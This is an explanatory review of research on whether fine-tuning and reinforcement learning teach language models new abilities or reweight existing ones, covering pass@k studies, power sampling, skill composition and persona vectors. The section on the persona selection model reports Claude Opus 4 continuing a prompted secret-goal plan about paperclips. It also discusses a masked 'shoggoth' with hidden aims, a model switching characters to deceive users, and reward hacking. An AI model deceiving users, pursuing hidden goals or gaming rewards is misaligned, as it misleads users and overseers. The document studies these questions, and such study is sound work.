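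The second reply concerns Liu and colleagues, who compressed a fine-tuning update to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that comes to 3 × 10⁹ bits, a hundred times the length of the compressed mathematics dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that such updates would be too long and too inaccurate to appear on their curves. They write that the one-bit result "understates" the information that fine-tuning adds, but their figures imply that it overstates the amount.

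They are right about fine-tuning on a single modest dataset, but the argument doesn't extend to a full course of post-training. SmolLM3's post-training data has 37.5 billion tokens. Even if each token compressed to one bit, the data would take up 12 times as much space as a one-bit update. The tuned SmolLM3 can reach 82.8% on GSM8K, while no program they found took the pretrained version past 58.4%. If one-bit compression of the difference between the two models worked as well as it did for Llama 2, it would give the pretrained model a much higher score with a sixteenth of the length of their longest program. That may be optimistic, since the difference would include the effects of midtraining, and Liu and colleagues compressed only fine-tuning updates.

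The third reply is to Chen and colleagues, who counted only what a new output layer could learn as superficial and concluded that mathematical reasoning requires more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, and the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than others they had found. They see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a linear layer can extract from the model's last hidden state.

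By the definition, this is the most convincing of the three replies. Llama-2-7B's output layer has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, so Chen and colleagues restricted where training could act but put almost no limit on how much information it could add. A short prompt, by contrast, adds very little information but affects the computation in every layer. However, the reply doesn't refute what Chen and colleagues observed. The late differences that their layer couldn't reproduce involve more than a new choice of tokens, even if some short program could produce them.

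### How tight the bounds are

The true task complexity can't be computed, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The length of a working program is only an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining two methods. They trained on a few examples, recorded the weight change from each batch, and then adjusted only how strongly each change affected each layer. This didn't improve the curves, and they say it's unclear whether the curves were already close to the limit or the combined method was poor.

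Other work suggests that the adapter programs, at least, could be much shorter. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters and then looked for the smallest compressed file that kept 90% of the improvement on held-out data. With mathematics data, the file needed only 0.41 bits per adapter number for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Counting 16 bits per number, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did for ordinary LoRA, would overstate these lengths by a factor of 15 to 40. Part of the reason may be that adapters can't hold 16 bits of information per number. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) got adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B to store about 2 bits of random text per number, although their full capacity may be higher.

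*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports similarly small upper bounds from a different method. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 1,600 bits. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of the gap.

David and colleagues also found that the number of bits needed depends on the combination of dataset and model. Of three datasets, one for labeling financial reports needed the fewest bits with six of the seven models they tested, but with Qwen2.5-7B the mathematics dataset needed fewer. They tried to predict the number of bits before training, using a statistic based on the data and the model. It ranked datasets well for the two models they had developed it on, but failed on others. How many bits a task takes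 to learn therefore has to be judged for each model, which agrees with defining complexity relative to a particular model's weights.

In another experiment, they showed that a longer update isn't always better. They trained an adapter on math questions with correct final answers but worked solutions from other problems. Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they compressed the same adapter heavily, the score rose to 82.9%, higher than without any adapter. The useful part of the update probably helped the model use a method it already had rather than teaching it a new one, because the solutions in the training data didn't match the questions.

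### Short programs can also teach

A short program can also teach a model something new instead of bringing out what it already had. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues compiled 100 news events. At 100 characters each, these would take up 80,000 bits uncompressed, less than a tenth of the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%.

A related measure tries to separate the two cases. When a program stores training examples, their compressed length is the cost of predicting each one just before the model learns from it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts from this the cost that would remain after training:

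$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the number of bits needed to encode example *i* when it first comes up, and *L*<sub>test</sub> is the average number needed to encode a new example with the finished model. Suppose that 1,000 examples take an average of 60 bits each during training, and that a new one takes 50 bits with the finished model. The program stores 60,000 bits, but only 10,000 of them reflect learning that helps with new examples. The rest is detail the model still can't predict, such as the choice between two equally good wordings. If the labels are random, the program may be just as long, but the excess description length is about zero.

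*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families and to tasks from arithmetic to instruction following. Eliciting an ability that a model already had took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

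The theory behind the measure offers an explanation. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind of reply is wanted, and the model can already produce it. The theory also predicts that a model will learn the format of the answers early and the ability itself more slowly, which matches the error counts of Raghavendra and colleagues. On this account, only the answer itself should be scored, so that rapid progress on format isn't mistaken for an ability the model already had.

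These measures don't show how often a model behaves a certain way before adaptation, because a very short program or a very small weight update can pick out a response that sampling would almost never find. The short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that the needed information is in the weights, but much weaker evidence that fine-tuning only makes common behaviors more common.

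Their three tasks are also modest, and none tests honesty, refusal of harmful requests or other traits that alignment fine-tuning is supposed to instill. To avoid confusion with AI safety research, they describe a model as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned". Even the IFEval programs depend on a tuned model, because a reasoning version of Olmo 3 32B wrote the answers in the training data.

They propose one application to safety. If a model contains little information about a dangerous task, in the sense of *I*(*T*<sub>δ</sub>; θ), then releasing its weights doesn't make the task much easier. This would be hard to establish in practice, because the calculation requires the length of the shortest program that does the task without any model, which they say they can't estimate. Finding a short program that does the task using the weights would show that the task is easy with the model,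 but failing to find one wouldn't rule that out.

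## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

When a problem's answer can be checked, researchers can sample a model many times before and after reinforcement learning and measure how often it succeeds. In 2025, such measurements started a dispute about whether this training teaches models to solve anything new.

### Learning from checked answers

A standard method of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several of the model's solutions to the same problem with each other. If solution *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, its weight in the update is

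$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If one solution in eight is correct, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, all the weights are zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

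Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group is useful. If each of *G* attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

If a model has a 0.5% success rate on a problem, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is about 4%. With a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 0.08%. A model therefore learns least from the problems it solves least often, and most of its progress on them has to come from training on other problems, which updates the same weights.

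### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, its pass@1 is 0.5% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or about 72%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. To estimate it, researchers draw *n* samples per problem, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what fraction of all possible sets of *k* samples includes a correct one:

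$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Comparing pass@k at small and large *k* can help to separate reweighting from new ability. Suppose a benchmark has only two problems.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, problem B | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 10% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 86% | 50% |

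The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt but much worse with 256, so their curves cross somewhere in between. After training, the model solves A reliably but no longer solves B. If the base model had never solved B in thousands of attempts and the trained model solved it 5% of the time, the trained model's curve would stay above the base model's at every *k* tested. Averages can hide a mix of gains and losses, though, since a model that gains ten problems and loses twelve also ends up below its base model.

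### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on a large scale. For mathematics, they compared base models from the Qwen2.5 family (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They used six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to the 2024 AIME, and set *k* as high as 128 on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME. Base and trained models got the same prompt, without worked examples.

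The trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding and in problems that include images, although most of the starting models in those tests were already tuned.

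They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. They conclude that the reasoning of trained models "remains bounded" by that of their base models.

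In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

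The share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) falls as training goes on, which has been taken as a sign that the range of problems it can solve is shrinking. But each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had seen each training problem about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the test problems. Much of the late training was therefore probably overfitting to a small set of problems, and training on a larger, more varied set might not narrow the model in this way.

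Early in training, the loss at large *k* is barely visible. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems. On MATH500 all six did, though by at most 1.2 points. These results fit the claim that training added little at large *k* better than the claim that it reduced performance there. However, Wu and colleagues found a net loss across benchmarks, with more questions losing a verified solution after training than gaining one.

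A pass@k curve is also noisier at its right-hand end. Yue and colleagues drew only as many samples as their largest *k*, so at that point a problem counts as solved if at least one sample was correct. A problem with a 0.5% success rate per sample would count as unsolved in 28% of tests with 256 samples.

In a comparison on two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions were also about as predictable under the base model as the base model's own more typical outputs, with predictability averaged per token. This fits reweighting, but high average predictability doesn't show that the base model would have found correct solutions to hard problems in practice.

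By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, clearly outperformed its base model over the whole range of *k*. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1. Their conclusion therefore applies to reinforcement learning as practiced in early 2025, not to post-training in general.

### Guesses, leaked problems and rare successes

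A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model solved the problem. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get about 23% of them right at least once in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a single correct answer in 1,024 attempts can still be weak evidence that a model is able to solve the problem.

Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check whether the models had reached correct answers by guessing. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 grade-school problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and the trained model had one to 23 of 25 such problems of its own. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid solutions to five of the six problems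 they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The numbers are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base models' success. Coding problems are a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

Leaked test problems could also favor base models at large *k*. A model that saw a solution in pretraining might reproduce it once in several hundred attempts, and that would count as reasoning ability. The coding benchmark in Yue and colleagues' study limits this risk because its problems date from August 2024 to January 2025, and the curves there looked similar. The AIME also gives a rough check, because the 2025 problems are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 40.0% on the 2024 problems and 26.7% on the 2025 ones, which could be a sign of leakage. But its tuned version improved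 from 46.7% on the 2024 problems to 53.3% on the 2025 ones.

Even a genuine success may be too rare to count as an ability. Yue and colleagues treat a problem as within a model's reach if any of *k* samples is correct. They accept that an extremely large *k* would make this meaningless, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is realistic. That is reasonable if a program can check the answers, because a user can run the base model 1,000 times and keep the answer that works. Without a checker, it is hard to pick out the one correct answer from 999 wrong ones. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 80%, pass@1,024 barely changes, but for a user who asks once, the model goes from unable to do the task to able to do it.

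### Sampling differently from an untrained model

If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to get similar results by sharpening the distribution directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this without training, worked examples or a checker. They sample from the base model's distribution *p* over whole solutions raised to a power:

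$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. In the exponential formula for preference training, this is pure reweighting, with the base model's own log probability as the reward.

Sampling each token at a low temperature, a common way to make a model's output less random, isn't equivalent to sampling from the power distribution. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete solution to the power α, so it takes into account where a first step leads. Low-temperature sampling applies the power only to the probabilities of the next token. Suppose a model starts a solution with A 40% of the time and can then continue in only one way, while it starts with B 60% of the time and then has three equally likely continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight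 of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so it favors B. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B only 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favors A, which leads to the single most likely solution.

Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would require the probabilities of all possible solutions. Karan and Du approximate it in steps.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
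2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how probable the old and new versions are and keeps one of them, usually the more probable.
4. After ten such attempts, the model goes on to the next block.

The table gives one-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning run used only mathematics problems.

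| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low-temperature sampling alone gives two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning (RL), and power sampling gives 87%. Power sampling also keeps the base model's variety. Its pass@k was higher than the RL-trained model's for every *k* above 1 and matched the base model's at large *k*. However, it generates about nine times as many tokens per answer. A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), rewrites from positions where the model is most uncertain instead of random ones and reports better results.

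This is good evidence that most of the one-attempt gain in ordinary runs of this kind was already available in the base model, though some of the comparisons are weaker evidence than others. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling beat reinforcement learning by 60 points on coding, but the training run had gone badly, raising the MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowering the coding score. MATH500 also leaves almost no room for reinforcement learning to show a new ability, because Qwen2.5 base models solve about 96% of its problems within 256 attempts. A method that only sharpens the base model would almost certainly look competitive on that test.

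In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that in pass@k studies, the gap between the RL-trained model and its base model closes at large *k* only on tasks where the base model already does well. They argue that experimenters should look at tasks where it doesn't.

### Problems the base model almost never solves

One way to find such tasks is to train for longer on harder problems. According to Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, the ProRL study of 2025 argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed to solve even with extensive sampling. But it's hard to know whether an ordinary model's pretraining data included similar solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling the pretraining data.

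One study pretrained a 12-layer network from scratch on an artificial puzzle. The puzzle's rules define which strings can stand for which letters, such as "ae" for "c" and "bc" for "a". The pretraining data consists of chains of single replacements in both directions. In the later task, the model must reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens. The reward depends only on the final letter and the format of the steps, so the model could also earn it by using an invalid replacement.

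The difficulty comes from the cap on length. At level 1, a solution with one rule per step just fits. At levels 2 to 5, such a solution exceeds the cap by a growing number of steps, so the model needs shortcuts. One shortcut combines the two rules above by replacing "bae" with "a" directly. The pretraining data never shows a shortcut as a single step.

| Difficulty level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
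| Pretrained model, pass@1,024 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, the model reliably solved problems from every level within 16 attempts. Because the rules are known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step. The model first got better at single replacements. Its use of valid shortcuts began to increase after about 5,000 iterations, and shortcuts became more common than single replacements by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier.

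Fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions, with the same problems and reward, improved it faster than GRPO at first, but progress then stalled. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how the two methods treat bad steps. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful solution, including invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are more common in failures.

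They then repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned through supervised fine-tuning to remove one gate at a time, and solved 39 of 40 circuits that this method could finish within the length limit. It rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

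In both experiments, the starting model had 64 times as many attempts as the trained one, but no more tokens per attempt. By the threshold definition that Wu and colleagues use, the trained model can do something the starting model could not do in practice. With a higher token limit, though, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time, so reinforcement learning added a faster procedure but not necessarily the ability to solve the problems. The starting model also already had the pieces of that procedure. When the pretraining data contained as many reductions but fewer of them in a row, reinforcement learning didn't produce the shortcuts reliably.

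### Combining known skills

Such shortcuts combine known steps, and most of the other evidence for new abilities also involves combining existing skills. Yuan and colleagues taught a model to predict the output of artificial string functions. Once it knew *f* and *g* separately, reinforcement learning on combinations let it work out *g*(*f*(*x*)) for pairs it hadn't seen, and then combinations of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task, as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

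The choice of training tasks was essential. When Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the single functions, the model got better at those but still couldn't combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry with data structures. A single task might be inserting a number into a list, while a combined task has several insertions and deletions in a row. Training on single tasks hardly helped with combined ones, but training on combined tasks improved both. Training on combined tasks with 5 to 10 operations also improved performance on tasks with up to 30, although accuracy fell as the tasks got longer.

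This helps to explain one negative result in *OMEGA* (2025). Models trained on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two together. The training set deliberately excluded such problems, and Yuan and colleagues also saw no combination under that condition. This doesn't so easily explain a second negative result, that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that called for a new kind of strategy.

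Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, disagree with Yuan and colleagues more directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with disguised numbers. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A solution can work forward or backward through the operations, and each method suits one kind of problem. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems.

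| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before reinforcement learning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could use both methods learned which one to use for which problem. The models that could use only one got better at it where there was room to, but never learned the other. In a further experiment, each training problem chained together three to five smaller problems. Reinforcement learning helped a lot if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two, and not at all if it had included no chains, even though the model could solve the smaller problems on their own.

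Krishnamurthy and colleagues say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The way GRPO learns may explain the difference. A model that can sometimes combine two functions gets a reward and can build on it, but a small model that has never seen a chain may fail on every chain of three to five parts and learn nothing. Qu's experiments with small models also suggest this, since some of the models needed supervised training on combined steps before reinforcement learning could help. If this is right, one group started with models that could already combine functions often enough to learn from the reward, and the other did not. Their work is also smaller in scale than commercial training. Each of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs took two to three hours on at most four processors, and they say that new strategies seem to emerge from continued training on harder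 problems.

Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could use more numbers than in training and write expressions with new structures. It learned expressions that split the work evenly before it learned long, lopsided ones, and some of the lopsided ones stayed unreliable. Pass@k alone wouldn't have revealed this, because it records only whether the model reached the target.

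### A curriculum with a teacher

Cai and colleagues used competition mathematics to try to push five models past the limit that Yue and colleagues had described. Their method has three stages, which they repeat three times.

1. The model attempts each training problem 256 times, and the number of attempts before the first success determines its difficulty.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solves rarely or never, and the model trains on them.
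3. Reinforcement learning follows on a range of problems that is hard but still includes some the model can solve.

On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts, and the final model solved 226 of them.

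The last figure overstates the progress, because some of those 538 failures were due to chance. If the starting model solves a problem once in 200 tries on average, it has a 28% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 72% chance of solving the problem in another 256, without any training. The total number of unsolved cases is a fairer measure. It fell from 538 to 350, and this net gain of 188 is still substantial, even though the final models also failed on 38 problems that their starting models had solved.

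The low starting scores are a more serious concern. Cai and colleagues report a one-attempt score of 17.7% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-7B, while Yue and colleagues report 34.5% and Karan and Du 49.8% for the same model. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B and a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 12.2% and 10.0% in 256 attempts, less than random guessing would give. Many of their outputs must have ended without a usable answer, perhaps because they hit the length limit or used the wrong format. In those cases, training may have taught the models to finish their answers, and even 256 samples didn't fairly measure what the starting models could do.

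The experiment also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the teacher's solutions. It includes the starting models and ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison, but no model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Those solutions add new information from a stronger model, and LIMO and s1 showed that even a few solutions can have large effects. The experiment therefore supports the claim that post-training can extend what a model solves in practice, but it provides weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning can do by itself.

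### Changes inside the network

Another approach is to look inside the network for new mechanisms. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) studied attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. They estimated which heads contribute most to the output on a given task, before and after post-training, and called a head emergent if it was in that group only afterwards. Post-training doesn't add heads, so an emergent head is an existing component with a new role.

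Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions produced many such heads, and most remained in use until the end of training. GRPO produced few, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways. This agrees with the finding that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights and tokens than supervised fine-tuning does.

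Tests of what these heads do gave mixed results. Switching off the emergent heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Switching them off in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The method also used different texts for the two kinds of model, with openings typical of each, so some heads may count as emergent only because they respond to a reasoning model's way of writing. Even a reliable count of emergent heads wouldn't settle the question, since using a pathway the base model already has more often can produce solutions it would almost never have sampled.

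### Small experiments and large training runs

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models and short training runs. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study has 32 billion parameters, and the longest run they trained themselves had 450 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000. Post-training has also grown enormously since InstructGPT. The 2025 results may therefore describe the effects of brief reinforcement learning on heavily pretrained models.

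There are reasons to expect more from longer runs. A model learns from a problem only after solving it at least once, so more problems at every level of difficulty give it more chances to advance to the next. The shortcuts in Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment became common only after thousands of iterations, and a run stopped after 450 would have shown only better use of known rules. Yue and colleagues direct their conclusion at current methods, and suggest that further scaling, better exploration and multi-turn training, in which a model interacts repeatedly with an environment, might overcome the limit. In multi-turn training, the model sees error messages and test results while it works, information that a base model answering in one go never has.

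However, larger runs don't necessarily lead to more new abilities. Some developers, including the Olmo 3 team, put worked solutions into midtraining. The base model can then already do more when reinforcement learning begins, so more of its final performance may come from reweighting.

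## Character traits in base models and what training on approval selects

Most of the measurements so far use tasks with a right answer. But developers use alignment fine-tuning mainly to shape a model's character, for example to make it honest or stop it from flattering users, and no simple program can check for such traits. Whether fine-tuning only reweights them is therefore a separate question, and the evidence on it is more indirect.

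### The persona selection model

In Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, post-training refines one of a base model's many characters, or personas. A base model has these personas because continuing a novel or a forum thread requires predicting what particular people would say next, which depends on their beliefs, aims and moods. When a user asks a tuned model a question, the model in effect predicts what one of these personas, the Assistant, would say.

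Some of their evidence comes from behavior that developers had no reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refers to "our ancestors" and "our biology". When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Because the prompt strongly steered the model toward describing a secret goal, the result shows what material the model draws on but little about how it usually behaves.

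Descriptions of a character can change a model's behavior, which is a stronger kind of evidence. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Studies of model internals support the same conclusion. Researchers can break a network's activity into features that each respond to some concept, and the features found in a base model usually carry over to its tuned version. Lu and colleagues found a direction in tuned models that tracks how Assistant-like a response is. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested three base models and their tuned versions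 on short scenes that convey an emotion without naming it. All six distinguished these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. This fits the view that the relevant concepts come from pretraining, but recognizing grief in a text is very different from having a character.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training does add something. They cite a study in which just under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model, and these were often related to refusal or to questions about the model's emotions. They also tested models on a prompt, written as the user's message, about a coin flip. Heads would mean a harmless probability problem and tails a request for help with poisoning a city's water, and the prompt broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the base model typically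 gave each outcome a probability of around 50%. Tuning had therefore changed the model's predictions even for text in the user's message, which the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

### Whether anything besides the character drives behavior

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a tuned model's behavior the Assistant character explains. On one view, the network has no aims of its own and runs the character as an operating system runs a program. On the opposite view, popularly drawn as a "shoggoth" (a tentacled monster) wearing a friendly mask, the network has alien aims and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those aims.

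They also describe an intermediate case. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users, and someone who studied only the characters would miss the deception.

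The coin-flip result is inconclusive, because the network might have preferences of its own or the Assistant's traits might leak into other text. Owain Evans, who worked on the first study of emergent misalignment (discussed below), guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behavior in models works through personas, according to a podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi. He thinks reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, may be an exception, because a drive to maximize reward may not be fully part of the Assistant's character.

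The persona selection model is also hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, then answered no, then yes. Few human characters behave like this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failed. That may be right, but a theory that can explain such cases as failed portrayals rules out very little. The word "refines" makes the theory even harder to refute, since refining a character could mean anything from a change of tone to new skills.

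Marks and colleagues expect that very large amounts of post-training will make tuned models less like their base models. They point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games and so no characters to select. But post-training grew a lot during 2025, and by the end of the year they hadn't found their account any less useful.

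### Persona vectors

If characters come from pretraining, their traits should be detectable in a base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) in 17 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining. They adapted a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues designed for tuned models.

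1. They write two descriptions of a man called Alex, one with the trait and one with its opposite.
2. After each description, the base model continues a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside".
3. A judge model scores every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and they discard those that score too low on either.
4. They average the network's internal activations at one layer over each set of continuations and subtract one average from the other.

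The result is the persona vector:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

To steer a model, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at the same layer while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here μ is the typical size of the activations, so *c* sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that size.

Usable persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The evil vector was at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humorous one barely worked even at the end of pretraining. Vectors from very early versions of the model also steered the fully tuned model toward the same traits.

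The effects are moderate. In the final base model, the usual evil vector raised the average score for evil from about 2 to about 14 out of 100. The scores varied widely, so the vector probably changed some answers a lot and many hardly at all.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues then applied the vectors after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened only the impolite vector, as one might expect from training on polite examples. The next stage, direct preference optimization, weakened the evil and sycophantic vectors, and the final reinforcement learning made little further difference. These results support the claim that preference training lowers the harmful traits, although the experiment measures how far a vector can push a model, not how often the model is evil or sycophantic without one.

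They conclude that pretraining "sets the persona" and post-training "only tunes its volume". The first claim has good support, but steering can't establish the second. Successful steering shows that later layers of the tuned model still respond to a direction that existed before tuning, but not that the model uses this direction in its ordinary answers or that tuning added no other mechanisms. A search for four known traits could miss such mechanisms. The weaker effect after preference training is ambiguous for the same reason. Training may have weakened the old trait, or it may have added a process that detects harmful text and counteracts it. Either change would produce similar trait scores.

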